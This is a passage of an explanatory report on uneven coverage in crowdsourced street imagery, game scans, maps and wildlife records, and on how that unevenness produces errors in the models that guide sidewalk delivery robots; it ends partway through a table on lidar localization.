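In Johannesburg, Google oversamples Midrand and Randburg and undersamples Soweto, the large group of townships in the south-west, while Mapillary does the opposite. This means that a larger share of Mapillary's Johannesburg pictures come from Soweto than would be expected from the roads, but Mapillary doesn't necessarily have more pictures of Soweto than Google has.

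Alpherts and colleagues suggest that volunteers may be less inclined to follow set routes, or may want to photograph areas that commercial providers have neglected. They did not interview any Mapillary contributors, so this is a guess. The evidence that income explains Google's pattern is also weak, because Google's images of Johannesburg matched an even spread over the roads about as well as they matched a spread weighted by household income.

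In Lima, the two providers' patterns were very similar. Combining both sources to even out a training set would therefore help a good deal in Johannesburg but very little in Lima, and anyone doing so would have to check the maps to see which case applied.

Amsterdam's city government makes its own street panoramas, and its policy is to photograph every neighbourhood each year, regardless of population, popularity or wealth. Drivers use a digital log of the roads they have finished. Even so, the centre is oversampled and the north and east are undersampled.

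Six interviews with people who manage the collection suggest that traffic and road works in the centre force drivers to give up and return another day. The city's software removes near-duplicate pictures only if they are from the same day, so the second visit adds a second set. Google's and Mapillary's images show a similar pattern in Amsterdam, and Alpherts and colleagues offer the same explanation for all three. This explanation seems less convincing for Mapillary, whose contributors have no route to finish and may just spend more time in the centre.

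Since 2023, three contractors have each photographed a separate part of Amsterdam for the city, with cameras of 48, 72 and 100 megapixels. One works from April to September and another from August to October. A model trained on these panoramas could confuse differences between districts with differences in season or camera, even if every street had the same number of pictures. Crowdsourced pictures presumably vary more than the contractors' panoramas, since contributors use different devices.

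### What a covered street leaves out

A street counts as covered once there is any photograph taken from it, regardless of what the photograph shows. Fan and colleagues tried to measure how much of the surroundings the camera recorded, using building facades in London. They used only Google's images, thinned to about one every 50 metres of road, and chose 41 areas of roughly five square kilometres each where OSM contained more than 90% of the buildings.

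They placed a point every two metres along each building's outline and drew straight lines to it from every image location within 50 metres. If another building crossed a line, they discarded it. That left trees, vans and people, which don't appear in building outlines. To deal with these, they ran a model that labels the contents of an image and cut each panorama into 12 slices. Leaving out sky and ground, they discarded the lines in any slice where buildings filled less than half of what remained. For each building they then calculated:

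facade coverage = points visible from at least one image ÷ all available points on the building

A building with five of its 40 available points visible has a facade coverage of 12.5%, close to the reported average of 12.4%.

Road coverage was generally between 0.8 and 1 in each of the small grid cells used for comparison, so by the usual measure this part of London is well photographed. Yet in most cells the mean facade coverage was below 0.1, and 37.6% of the buildings were not visible in any image. Coverage was poorest deep inside neighbourhoods, far from the high streets, where plants and people also blocked more of the view. Industrial, business and mixed-use buildings were overrepresented and homes were underrepresented, which is a drawback for delivery robots because they often have to find somebody's home.

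Some of the shortfall comes from the method. Using images every 10 metres instead of every 50 raised facade coverage noticeably, and the geometry ignores height, so a tower visible over a low roof counts as hidden. Fan and colleagues say they count only "public" facades but don't explain precisely how they excluded back walls. Any that remain in the calculation would be hidden from a robot on the street too. The result therefore doesn't show that a robot would find 90% of its view unfamiliar.

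A robot on the sidewalk sees things that a camera car misses. Parked cars can hide the kerb from the road, and a car can't enter a courtyard or a footpath between two blocks. Fan and colleagues' review cites earlier work that found significant measurement errors for sidewalks, greenery and roads when comparing pedestrians' and vehicles' views of the same street. Mapillary contributors on foot can fill some of these gaps, and the review cites a study in which the range of viewing angles improved as contributions along a street accumulated. Nobody seems to have repeated the facade measurement with Mapillary's images, and neither that study nor the one of 28 cities tested an embodied agent.

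### Matching a camera view to a scan

Facades matter most for visual positioning because the software needs fixed surfaces to recognise. According to Science News Explores, GPS is accurate to about 4.9 metres in open areas, whereas a city sidewalk is about 1.2 metres wide. A robot usually can't determine from GPS alone whether it is on the sidewalk or in the road. The error grows among tall buildings, where the signals bounce off walls.

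Niantic Spatial's software looks for surfaces and structures that appear both in the robot's camera view and in a 3D map made from scans. It uses these matches to calculate the camera's position and direction. In *Ground Truth*, the company's introduction to version 2.0, Hayden (2026) puts the precision in scanned places at close to a centimetre. A company graphic that Science News Explores reproduced gives about 15 centimetres, which would still be precise enough to keep a robot on a sidewalk.

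In March 2026, when it announced the partnership with Coco, Niantic Spatial promised "global coverage without pre-scanning". The promise is easy to misread, because positions in unscanned places are less accurate. Niantic Spatial's documentation for app developers separates the two cases:

| | With a scanned map of the place | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Method | match the camera view to the map | combine GPS with motion sensors and, optionally, a cloud service that analyses the camera view |
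| Best accuracy state | precise | coarse |
| If GPS is lost | can continue while the match holds | position can become unavailable |

The cloud service accepts an image only with a GPS position, so it can correct a poor position but cannot work without one. In some regions the first response can take 60 seconds or longer. The documentation describes a product for phone apps, and Coco's robots may use a different version, but the two cases show why it still matters where people have made scans.

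Even a scanned map can give a robot the wrong position if the map is slightly rotated. The company has to align each scan with geographic coordinates, and a rotation error produces a position error that grows with distance from the map's centre. If a map is one degree off, a device 50 metres from the centre gets a position that is wrong by about 0.9 metres, or three quarters of the width of that sidewalk.

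Coco, Niantic Spatial's first robotics partner, also wants the system to help its robots stop at the right spot to collect or hand over food. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Gioino in March that it was "very early" in the collaboration. After version 2.0 went global in April, Science News Explores reported that the two companies were still fitting the robots with it, and that the robots meanwhile relied on detailed maps, GPS and other sensors.

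Google also offers a visual positioning system, which matches camera views against a 3D model derived from Street View and works wherever Street View has coverage. Its gaps should therefore depend on where Google has driven, while the gaps in a system built on game scans should depend on where people played.

### How much the system still depends on players

Accounts differ widely on how much players' images contributed to training the positioning model. Popular Science's *‘Pokémon Go’ players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* says the model was trained on players' pictures and mentions no other source. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku in June 2026 that the scans were "one component" in the training of its models. It added that Pokémon Go no longer shares data with it and that scanning in the game has ended.

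Separating training from the stored maps resolves part of the disagreement. Brian McClendon, the company's chief technology officer, told Gioino that it treats player data as very high-quality training data for use with other, poorer data sets. The aim is to train a model on places with many good scans so that it can find a position from the sparser pictures available elsewhere. The players' scans would then help the model work even in a city where nobody had ever played, and would continue to help after new scans stopped arriving.

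The stored maps, however, need scans of the particular place. Hayden (2026), in *The Large Geospatial Model Powering Embodied AI at Scale*, says that Niantic Spatial now builds its maps from a variety of sensors and from customers' and partners' data, and that robot fleets will eventually contribute too. The company has not published the share of its current maps that comes from players, so one can safely say only that player scans were the basis of the first system and helped train the current models, and that Pokémon Go supplies no new scans.

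All of these statements come from a company with a commercial interest in the answer. When it spoke to Kotaku, it was also responding to questions about viral reports that linked players' scans to military drones, so it had a reason to play down the scans' importance. The publishers of those reports had a reason to exaggerate it.

### Where the games sent people

Niantic began giving Pokémon Go players scanning tasks in 2020, according to Popular Science, and players could scan only the places the game offered. Players of Ingress, an earlier Niantic game, had proposed many of those places. Where Pokémon Go players could scan therefore depended on where Ingress players had gone years before and what they thought was worth visiting.

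In *The Geography of Pokémon GO*, Colley, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2017) combined a survey of 375 players in five countries with a statistical analysis of the game's locations. They found that the game favoured urban areas and neighbourhoods with smaller minority populations. The study predates the scanning tasks, so it describes where players could later make scans, not how many they made. Scans could be even more concentrated than the game locations if players mostly scanned the busiest ones.

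Part of this skew helps delivery robots, because dense city centres, where tall buildings degrade GPS, also have the most landmarks and players. Robots are most likely to have trouble in dense neighbourhoods where GPS is poor and the games had few locations, since they might have only a coarse position to rely on. Niantic Spatial or Coco could fix this by scanning the streets on Coco's routes, and may already have done so. Nobody has publicly traced a failure of one of Coco's robots to the placement of game locations.

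## Urban, wealth and access skews in citizen-science records

Most people who record wildlife choose where to do it, as Mapillary's photographers do. Ecologists have measured the resulting uneven coverage in much more detail than anyone has for street photographs or phone scans. They generally find more records where access is easy, near towns, and in wealthier neighbourhoods, although each pattern has exceptions. The records in these studies come mostly from volunteers, and none of the studies involved embodied agents.

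### What an empty square means

iNaturalist is an app and website where people upload sightings of whatever plants and animals they like. It has no records of searches that found nothing, so a square without hedgehog sightings may simply be one that nobody searched. Somebody may also have seen a hedgehog there and not bothered to upload it. Even a busy square is weak evidence that dull species are absent. *The City Nature Challenge as an urban BioBlitz*, which examines a recording event in Berlin, points out that participants more often photograph eye-catching things such as flowering plants and birds.

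eBird users also go where they like, but they submit checklists that include the time they spent, the distance they covered and the method they used. If a birdwatcher marks a checklist as complete, any species missing from it went undetected on that visit. It could still have been there. Suppose that a birdwatcher has a 30% chance of detecting a certain species on any one visit to a place where it lives. The chance of missing it on n independent visits is 0.7ⁿ, which is 70% for one visit and about 3% for ten. Ten complete checklists without the species are therefore good evidence of absence. But if no birdwatcher has ever visited a square, eBird is as uninformative about it as iNaturalist.

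Planned surveys can fill some of those squares. The Christmas Bird Count, for example, has set dates, locations and routes (Grade, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating the use of semi-structured crowdsourced data to quantify inequitable access*). If organisers include places that few volunteers would choose, a zero there means that someone looked and found nothing.

With opportunistic sightings, researchers have to infer the effort from the sightings themselves. Mair and Ruete (2016), in *Explaining Spatial Variation in the Recording Effort of Citizen Science Data*, used records of related species for this. If people have reported many butterflies in a square but never a particular species, that species is more likely to be absent than if nobody has reported any butterflies at all. They gave each square an "ignorance score":

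ignorance = h ÷ (n + h)

Here n is the number of records from the whole group, and h is the number the researcher considers enough to halve the ignorance. With h = 1, a square with no records scores 1, a square with one record scores 0.5, and a square with nine scores 0.1. With h = 50, the square with nine records would score 0.85. Choosing h takes judgement, so Mair and Ruete repeated their analysis with values from 1 to 50.

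### Paths, roads and nature reserves

Tiago, Ceia-Hasse and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial distribution of citizen science casuistic observations for different taxonomic groups*, studied 368,030 sightings from BioDiversity4All, a Portuguese website similar to iNaturalist. They divided mainland Portugal into 3,816 squares of five by five kilometres, more than a quarter of which had no sightings. For each of eight groups of species, they modelled the number of sightings in a square using its forest and other natural land, wetland, roads, footpaths, population and altitude. They used zero-inflated negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely and include many zeros.

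Squares with more paths had significantly more sightings for seven of the eight groups. The exception was mushrooms, whose 1,175 sightings may have been too few to reveal an effect. For all groups combined, the coefficient for path density was 0.86. The model uses a log scale, so an extra kilometre of path per square kilometre multiplied the expected number of sightings by e^0.86, or about 2.4, all else being equal and leaving aside the part of the model that handles surplus zeros. Road density was significant only for butterflies.

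Four of the website's 1,398 volunteers supplied half of the sightings, so a few people's favourite walks could explain much of the pattern. The model also treats neighbouring squares as independent, although they tend to be alike, so the results are probably less certain than their significance levels suggest.

The Southern African Bird Atlas has a stricter protocol. Volunteers pick a grid cell, roughly eight by nine kilometres, and spend at least two hours there listing every bird species they encounter, while trying to visit all of its habitats. Hugo and Altwegg (2017), in *The second Southern African Bird Atlas Project*, found that volunteers had visited about 75% of the cells in South Africa, Lesotho and Swaziland (now Eswatini) at least once between 2007 and 2016. Fewer than 16% had ten or more visits. They then modelled the number of visits per cell separately for nine regions of South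 Africa:

| Cells had more visits if they had | Regions with a significant effect | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| more protected land | 9 of 9 | none |
| a birding hub nearby | 7 of 9 | Limpopo, Northern Cape |
| a major road nearby | 7 of 9 | greater Gauteng, Mpumalanga |
| more urban land | 7 of 9 | Mpumalanga, North West |

The hub result is partly circular because Hugo and Altwegg picked the hubs from the cells with the most visits, so it mainly confirms that busy cells have busy neighbours. The road result is more informative. Being close to a road made little difference to visits in Gauteng, the region around Johannesburg and Pretoria, because it has good roads nearly everywhere, but made a large difference in the Northern Cape, where major roads are scarce.

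Protected land had the clearest statistical effect in six of the nine regions. Volunteers may expect more birds or better scenery there, and reserves also tend to have tracks and places to stay. The atlas's organisers also contributed to the pattern by setting "birding challenges" in areas such as Kruger National Park.

Professional scientists' records are also spatially skewed. According to *Revealing biases in insect observations*, academic records of insects in Spain and Portugal cluster near protected areas and cities, while citizen-science records cluster near cities and roads. Volunteers covered more of the area, leaving only five grid cells empty, but their records have become more clustered since 1982.

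### Records near people

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) is an international database that combines volunteers' sightings with museum collections and professional surveys. *A Global, Taxon-Stratified, High-Resolution Sampling-Effort Dataset* (El-Gabbas, 2026) maps about three billion GBIF records on a grid of roughly one-kilometre cells. Cells covering 0.93% of the world's land held 95% of the records, and about 95% of the land had none.

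These figures depend heavily on cell size. A birdwatcher who spends two hours in one of the South African atlas's cells could easily leave most of its one-kilometre squares unvisited. This is partly why three quarters of that atlas looks covered and nearly all of the world looks blank. Concentration alone also doesn't establish an urban skew, since some of the crowded cells are presumably in nature reserves.

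Mair and Ruete's Swedish study is a more direct test. They calculated ignorance scores for 13 groups of species in 4,829 squares of ten by ten kilometres, using records from 2000 to 2014, and compared the scores with population, roads, paths and terrain. Ignorance fell as population rose, and it fell fastest in the most sparsely populated areas. For butterflies, the fitted curve reached a score of 0.5, which means a single record in fifteen years, at about three people per square kilometre. For amphibians, it reached that score at about 14. In general, the logarithm of population explained the scores better than population itself, so an increase from one resident per square kilometre to ten mattered far more than adding nine residents per square kilometre in a city.

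However, beetles, plants, fungi, mosses and birds had the lowest ignorance scores at intermediate road densities. People had recorded these groups less both in the wilderness and in the most built-up squares. Perhaps recorders prefer the edge of town, or perhaps these groups are scarcer in city centres. The ignorance score can't be used to separate these explanations.

### Redlining, income and race

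In the 1930s, a US government agency called the Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded urban neighbourhoods from A to D by how safe they seemed for mortgage lending. Residents' race and immigrant background were among the criteria. Its maps showed D areas in red, hence the name "redlining". In *Uneven biodiversity sampling across redlined urban areas in the United States*, a preprint of a study published in 2023, Ellis-Soto, Chapman and Locke compared these grades with modern bird records in nearly 10,000 neighbourhoods across 195 cities.

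The published version used about 12.3 million records, most of them from recent decades and many from eBird. The science magazine Eos reported that A areas had about 1,600 records per square kilometre and D areas about 700. About 8% of A areas and 13% of D areas had no records at all. The preprint, which used a smaller data set, found that record density was 69% lower in D areas than in A areas, even after adjusting for greenery, protected open space and population density.

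Bulla and Mikula's *Replication of “Historical redlining is associated with increasing geographical disparities”* did not support the 2023 study's further claim that the disparity had grown by 35.6% in twenty years. They found a coding error that had duplicated data in the trend analysis, and could not find any code for the 35.6% figure. Their own models confirmed that D areas had fewer records, but showed a different trend. Record density in A areas was about twice that in D areas in the early 2000s and about four and a half times by 2020, with most of the growth in two bursts, before 2010 and after 2018.

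Bulla and Mikula stress that the absolute gap was small, at most about 25 records per square kilometre per year, but whether it matters depends on how the data are used. A gap of 25 with a ratio of 4.5 means about 32 records a year against seven, and seven are too few to learn much about a neighbourhood's birds. More seriously, the national pattern did not hold in every city. In some, D areas had more records than A areas, and in others, which grade had more depended on how much weight the average gave to a few very popular spots.

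*Historic residential segregation impacts biodiversity data availability disparately* (Ellis-Soto and Chapman, 2026) extended the work to 58.9 million GBIF records of plants, fungi and animals. A areas had more records than D areas for every group, again after adjustment. The estimated number of species differed only for birds, but the estimates for poorly recorded groups were unrealistically low everywhere, so they do not show that other wildlife is equally rich in both kinds of neighbourhood. *Historical redlining is associated with disparities in wildlife biodiversity* (Estien, Fidino and colleagues, 2024) used iNaturalist data from four Californian cities and concluded that redlined areas have fewer species in six groups, including birds, mammals and insects. Redlined areas may therefore have fewer records partly because they have fewer animals.

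These studies used maps from the 1930s, but Grade and colleagues looked at present-day residents, counting complete eBird checklists from 2006 to 2016 in 740 census tracts around Boston and 861 around Phoenix. Tracts with higher incomes and more white residents had more checklists in both cities, even after the team accounted for green space and, in Phoenix, desert and cropland. An extra $10,000 of median household income was associated with about 7% more checklists in Boston and 6% more in Phoenix. A 10-percentage-point higher share of white residents was associated with about 15% more checklists in Boston and 26% more in Phoenix. These percentages are converted from the study's coefficients and are less accurate for tracts with very few checklists. The best models explained about a third of the variation between tracts in Boston but only 13% in Phoenix.

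The pattern also appears in iNaturalist data. Slatin, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *Segregation, socioeconomics, and urban design produce spatial bias*, studied 11,066 observations in Saint Louis and found that the best predictors of spatial bias were socioeconomic status, racial and ethnic diversity, the location of historically segregated areas, and accessible green space. By contrast, Grade and colleagues cite a study of Buffalo, New York, that found no significant effect of socioeconomic factors. However, birdwatchers had submitted checklists from only 50 of the 287 areas, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect.

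The skew may arise partly because birdwatchers live in wealthier, whiter neighbourhoods and record close to home. About 95% of registered eBird users in the United States are white. But Grade and colleagues note that users do not submit most of their checklists from around their homes, so where they live can explain only part of the skew. Ellis-Soto and Chapman add that people in D areas may watch wildlife without time to report it, or without knowing the platforms exist.

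### Why the causes are hard to separate

In Sweden, Mair and Ruete found that roads explained recording effort better than paths did, while in Portugal, Tiago and colleagues found the reverse. Naturalists in the two countries may behave differently, but the different statistical methods alone could also explain the contrast. In Portugal, road density had a correlation of 0.68 with the logarithm of population and 0.80 with built-up land. Tiago and colleagues put all their variables into one model, which could have attributed an effect of roads to population. Mair and Ruete tested each variable separately, so the effect they measured for roads could include the effects of correlated variables such as population.

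Researchers often deal with closely correlated variables by dropping some of them. Tiago and colleagues left out built-up land. In Phoenix, Grade and colleagues left out population density and tract size because both were closely related to income. Dropping variables makes the model more stable but doesn't separate the causes. The Phoenix coefficient for income may include some of the effect of living in a spacious suburb.

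Greenery is harder to account for, because neither adjusting for it nor leaving it out isolates the effect of redlining. Ellis-Soto and colleagues cite a study of 37 US cities in which neighbourhoods with mostly US-born white residents in the 1930s now have 43% tree cover on average, against 23% for those where ethnic minorities lived. If redlining reduced investment, which led to fewer trees and therefore fewer birdwatchers, adjusting for trees would remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. But the 1930s assessors also gave better grades to areas near parks, so some of the greenery came before the grades, and leaving it out would attribute to redlining a difference that already existed.

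In Bulla and Mikula's reanalysis, the difference between A and D areas in the chance of having any records depended on which variables they adjusted for. It shrank when they adjusted only for neighbourhood size and grew again when they added greenery, protected land, population and climate.

Uneven recording can even make unrelated things look related. Suppose income and bird diversity are unrelated, and birdwatchers visit a neighbourhood if it is either wealthy or has many bird species. The poor neighbourhoods in the data will then all have many species, and an analyst will conclude that diversity falls as income rises. Statisticians call this collider bias. Grade and colleagues reproduced it with simulated neighbourhoods, where the correlation was close to zero in the full set and clearly negative once they removed the ones that birdwatchers would skip.

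A variable can predict where the gaps are in one city without causing them, but it may then fail to predict them in another. If income predicts recording in Boston mainly because rich suburbs there have attractive woods, it may not predict recording in a city whose woods are beside its poorest districts. Farook, Haklay and Tupikina compared iNaturalist records in Colombo, La Paz, London and the San Francisco Bay Area and found that, despite some similarities, the spatial biases depended on the local context. The detailed evidence on wealth and race described here comes from the United States, so it is risky to assume the same pattern elsewhere.

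### Coverage of places and coverage of conditions

Uneven recording does less harm if the neglected places resemble the ones that people visit. Geographic coverage is how many places have data, while environmental coverage is how much of the range of conditions has data. In a country with 1,000 squares and ten climates, volunteers could sample every climate by visiting 50 squares, five in each, but they would miss one if they visited 900 squares and stayed out of the desert.

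Hugo and Altwegg checked this for the bird atlas. They combined rainfall, summer temperature and winter temperature into a single scale from hot and dry to mild and wet, divided it into ten classes, and crossed these with seven vegetation types. Merging the smallest combinations left 27 environmental zones. If volunteers had ignored the environment when choosing where to go, a zone with 10% of the cells would have had about 10% of the visited cells.

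The real distribution was far from even. Volunteers visited more than 70% of the cells in the grasslands and wetter savanna. In the Nama Karoo, a large semi-desert, and in the driest savanna, fewer than 5% of the cells had ten or more visits. The uneven geographic coverage therefore also skewed the records toward some environments, which El-Gabbas describes as a common outcome.

Despite these skews, volunteers had already found more than 80% of the species that probably live in each of most zones. The number of visits alone was a poor guide to how complete a zone's records were. The driest savanna reached 87% with few visits because it has fewer species to find, while one zone of fynbos, the shrubland of the Cape, had plenty of visits but stayed below 72%.

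However, the test covered only climate and broad vegetation types. Hugo and Altwegg point out that visits in the dry zones tend to be near settlements and along roads, where the habitat is unlike the surrounding semi-desert. Pied crows, for example, have spread into dry regions and live around human developments there. A two-hour visit to a Karoo village would count as sampling the semi-desert, even if the birdwatcher recorded only village birds. People who check a robot's training images must similarly choose which conditions to count. A set of photographs could include every climate and type of road but hardly any courtyards.

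### How far the pattern carries over to maps

Birdwatchers, street photographers and local OSM mappers all choose where to record, so their data probably all have some access skew, but different things attract them. Protected land drew bird atlas volunteers in every region of South Africa, and Portuguese grid squares with more wetland had more bird sightings. A nature reserve has few crossings to map and few customers for a delivery robot. Using birdwatching effort to predict where sidewalk data are good would therefore be very inaccurate around reserves and marshes. It would also miss the work of remote mappers, who have drawn most of the buildings in some poor cities.

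The wealth skew may carry over better to other crowdsourced data, at least in the United States. Pokémon Go's locations were more common in neighbourhoods with smaller minority populations, much as eBird's checklists are in Boston and Phoenix. The pattern may not generalise to other countries, since Mapillary's contributors photographed Soweto more than its share of Johannesburg's roads would predict.

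Repeat visits also matter less for maps than for bird records. Ornithologists want ten visits to a cell because a bird may be silent or elsewhere on any given morning, but a crossing does not move, and one careful mapper can record every crossing on a street in an afternoon. A district with five mapping visits could have as complete a map as one with fifty, so the large ratios in bird records probably exaggerate the differences to expect in maps of fixed features. Those ratios may be a better guide to differences in training photographs, because each extra picture gives a district more weight unless developers limit it.

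## How a missing record becomes a wrong prediction

Extra photographs of a district give it extra weight in training, and a short calculation shows how much that matters. Let p(x) be how often a robot meets scenes of type x, and let e(x) be the effort, meaning the chance that contributors record such a scene. The training data then have the density

q(x) = p(x)e(x) ÷ Z

where Z is the average effort, which makes the shares add up to one. If effort is the same everywhere, it cancels out, and the training data are a fair sample of what the robot meets. Otherwise they overstate whatever contributors prefer to record.

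Suppose that a robot spends half its time in the city and half in the country, and that contributors are nine times as likely to photograph an urban scene as a rural one. Urban scenes then make up 90% of the training data. Suppose also that the trained model gets 5% of urban scenes wrong and 30% of rural ones:

average error on data like the training data = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

average error in use = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

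The model is the same in both lines, and only the mix of scenes differs. A developer who set aside a random part of the collected data for testing would get the lower figure.

Real differences in effort can be far larger than nine to one. Ecologists use the same formula for wildlife records. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) applied it to 36 species of eucalypt in south-eastern Australia and estimated that the records included about three in every thousand trees near Sydney, but only three in every ten million in rugged country inland.

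Uneven effort also affects what a model learns, because training lowers the average error over the training data. In the example, a change that cut the urban error by one percentage point and raised the rural error by eight would lower that average, since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 8. When the model is used, the same change would add 3.5 points to the average error. A model faces this trade-off only if it can't fit both kinds of scene well.

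### Missing labels

So far every photograph has had a correct label. But when the labels come from OSM, a photograph of a sidewalk that nobody has mapped is labeled "no sidewalk". *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the general problem. In such data, a positive label means that the feature exists, but a missing label can mean either that the feature is absent or that nobody recorded it, as with an empty square in wildlife records.

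Suppose that, within some area, volunteers have mapped each real sidewalk with the same probability c, whatever it looks like. Then for any photograph x:

P(mapped | x) = c × P(real | x)

The robot needs the probability on the right, P(real | x). But *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that a classifier estimates the probability on the left if it treats every unlabelled example as a negative.

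Suppose 60% of scenes have a sidewalk and volunteers have mapped 20% of those sidewalks. The map then shows a sidewalk in 0.2 × 60% = 12% of scenes. A model trained on this map learns an average probability of 12% and predicts "no sidewalk" in every scene. Its predictions match the map in 88% of scenes but are correct only in the 40% that have no sidewalk.

Even when the sidewalk is unmistakable and P(real | x) is 1, the model learns to predict 20%, because only a fifth of such photographs have the label. If c is below one half, no photograph can raise the model's estimate above 50%. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the average would be roughly 12% with a thousand scenes and almost exactly 12% with a million.

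Multiplying by a constant leaves the order of the photographs unchanged, so those with the highest scores are still the most likely to show a sidewalk. If c is known, dividing by it recovers the true probability (12% ÷ 0.2 = 60%). The map alone can't supply c, because a labelled share of 12% could mean that 60% of scenes have sidewalks and a fifth of those are mapped, or that 30% have sidewalks and two fifths are mapped. One way to estimate c that Bekker and Davis describe is to find a subset in which every example is positive. For sidewalks, this could be 100 streets where a city survey has confirmed them. If OSM has sidewalks on 20 of those streets, c is about 20%, provided that volunteers map sidewalks on other streets at the same rate.

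A constant c is an idealisation, because people tend to label the examples that are easier to obtain or more obvious, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. Cobeli and colleagues list tree canopies among the things that hide sidewalks in aerial images, so volunteers who trace from such images will probably miss more features on leafy streets. Take two invented street photographs:

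| Photograph | Chance that it shows a real crossing | Chance that volunteers mapped such a crossing | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear stripes under trees | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| doubtful markings in the open | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Now the order is wrong as well, and dividing by a single value of c would not correct it.

The mapping rate also differs between districts, and the effect depends on whether the model can tell the districts apart. Imagine two districts with equal numbers of photographs, where volunteers have mapped 90% of the sidewalks in one and 20% in the other. If the districts look alike, the model learns 55% for a clear sidewalk in either, and correctly predicts "sidewalk" in both. If their houses look different, it can learn 90% for one style of street and 20% for the other, and it will miss the sidewalks in the poorly mapped district. A more capable model, which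 picks up more local detail, could therefore do worse there. (This follows from the formula and not from an experiment.)

Ho and colleagues' bird's-eye-view model learns from OSM labels. Missing sidewalks should affect it less than OSM's raw completeness suggests, because their software infers many of them, but it does not infer missing crossings.

### Four cases and their remedies

An under-recorded district can lead to errors in four different ways:

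| Case | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Rare inputs | a few rural photographs, correctly labelled | more such photographs, or more weight on the existing ones |
| Absent inputs | no photographs of unpaved lanes | collecting some |
| Absent labels | photographs of sidewalks that the map lacks | correcting the labels, or estimating how many are missing |
| A cue that changes its meaning | a red strip that is a cycle path in one city and a sidewalk in another | labelled local examples, plus information about where the robot is |

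An input is absent when the training set lacks that kind of scene, not just data from a particular place. Ecologists draw the same distinction between environmental and geographic coverage. If a suburb has unpaved lanes and the training set has none, weighting can't help because there are no examples of unpaved lanes to weight.

Identical pictures of the red strip have different correct answers in the two cities, so a model that uses only the picture cannot be right in both, however evenly contributors have photographed the cities.

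One neighbourhood can easily have several of these problems. Ackland and Basiri expect models trained on OSM to overlook sparsely mapped areas and to learn incorrect relationships where the data exist but are poor.

### What the records cannot reveal

Fithian and colleagues explain why the records alone usually cannot show how much is missing. If a region had twice as many trees and observers were half as likely to record each one, the expected records would be the same. The data depend only on the product of abundance and effort, just as the labelled share of scenes depends only on the product of c and the true share.

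Some patterns can still be recovered from unevenly reported data. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) gives the example of koalas whose numbers depend on elevation and that people mostly report near roads. An analyst who adjusts for distance from roads can still learn which elevations koalas prefer. But sightings alone can't show whether koalas avoid roads, because people's use of roads also affects where koalas are reported. In the same way, if volunteers mostly map near railway stations, the map can't show whether crossings are more common there. Hefley (2013), in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*, concludes that information about the chance of detection has to come from other data.

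However, Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026) show in *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* that an analyst can sometimes separate abundance from effort if the chance of a record varies between places and follows a curve that levels off at 100%. When that chance is low everywhere, the data cover only the bottom of the curve, where it is nearly exponential, and abundance and effort are almost inseparable. In simulations with low chances, the team's estimates of the overall levels of abundance and effort were much less reliable than its estimates of how they varied with local conditions. Combining several years of records only partly helped, so the method is still least reliable where people record little.

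With zero effort, even this possibility disappears, because the product is zero whether a district has no crossings or a hundred. For a trained model, zero effort means q(x) = 0. The training data then contain no examples of that kind of scene, so they provide no evidence about the right answer or about how often the model gets it right.

Unlabeled photographs of the new district are not enough on their own to determine a model's accuracy there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new setting only with assumptions that fix the relation between input and correct answer there. Assuming covariate shift fixes this relation, but only for kinds of input that the training data include.

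Suppose that a model labels a scene as a crossing if and only if it has visible stripes. In its home city, 90 of 100 crossings have visible stripes, and so do 30 of 100 other scenes, such as parking bays. In a new district, 42 of 100 photographs show stripes. One explanation is that crossings look the same there but are rarer. Twenty crossings would produce 18 striped photographs and the 80 other scenes would produce 24, for a total of 42, and the model would mislabel 26 of the 100. Another explanation is covariate shift, where a striped scene is as likely to be a crossing as it was at home. The model would then mislabel about 18. The photographs fit both explanations equally well, so someone has to label a sample to find out which is right.

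### Gaps in a map that the robot consults

A route planner can use only the paths in its map. Removing a path can lengthen the best route or cut it off, but can never shorten it. If nobody has mapped a 40-metre alley, the robot may go 400 metres around the block. If the only footbridge over a canal is missing from the map, the planner finds no route at all. Missing barriers have the opposite effect, since an unmapped flight of steps makes a route look shorter than it is for a wheeled robot.

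Small errors in how a map's lines connect can be as bad as missing paths. If two mapped sidewalks stop half a metre apart, a route planner may treat them as unconnected. Cobeli and colleagues found many such gaps in sidewalk maps that software had extracted from aerial images. They warn that flawed sidewalk maps, whatever their origin, can direct pedestrians into dead ends or onto roads without crossings.

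A missing crossing can also divert the robot. The Zurich robot's trials give some idea of what a camera can fix. On one trip, the robot's estimated position drifted up to 12.7 metres from the route as it approached a crossing, but the robot still crossed on the stripes because Patel and colleagues had designed it to find them with the camera. In a simulation where a construction fence closed a street on the route, the path-drawing model did not draw a path through the fence. The robot continued along the sidewalk and then requested a new route.

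The camera therefore helped when the position was wrong and when a mapped path was closed. A path missing from the map is harder to deal with, because the planner sends the robot another way and the camera can detect the path only if the robot happens to pass it. However, someone else can supply the missing information. The same system completed a simulated 127-metre trip without a map, using six directions of the kind a passer-by might give.

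OSM can also help a robot work out where it is. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Hierarchical Re-Localization in OpenStreetMap via Semantic Alignment* (Zou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) converts a photograph into a rough top-down view of its surroundings, then shifts and rotates this view over the map to find the best match. With Mapillary photographs and a search area 128 metres wide, the estimated position was within five metres of the true one 66% of the time, and within one metre 17% of the time.

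Missing buildings give such methods less to match. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Motorized LiDAR Scanning Control for Robust Localization with OpenStreetMap*, tested this by deleting building outlines from OSM data in a simulation of a two-kilometre route around a campus. The simulated robot used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses:

| Lidar | Mean position error, original map | Mean position error, buildings deleted |
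|---|---|---|
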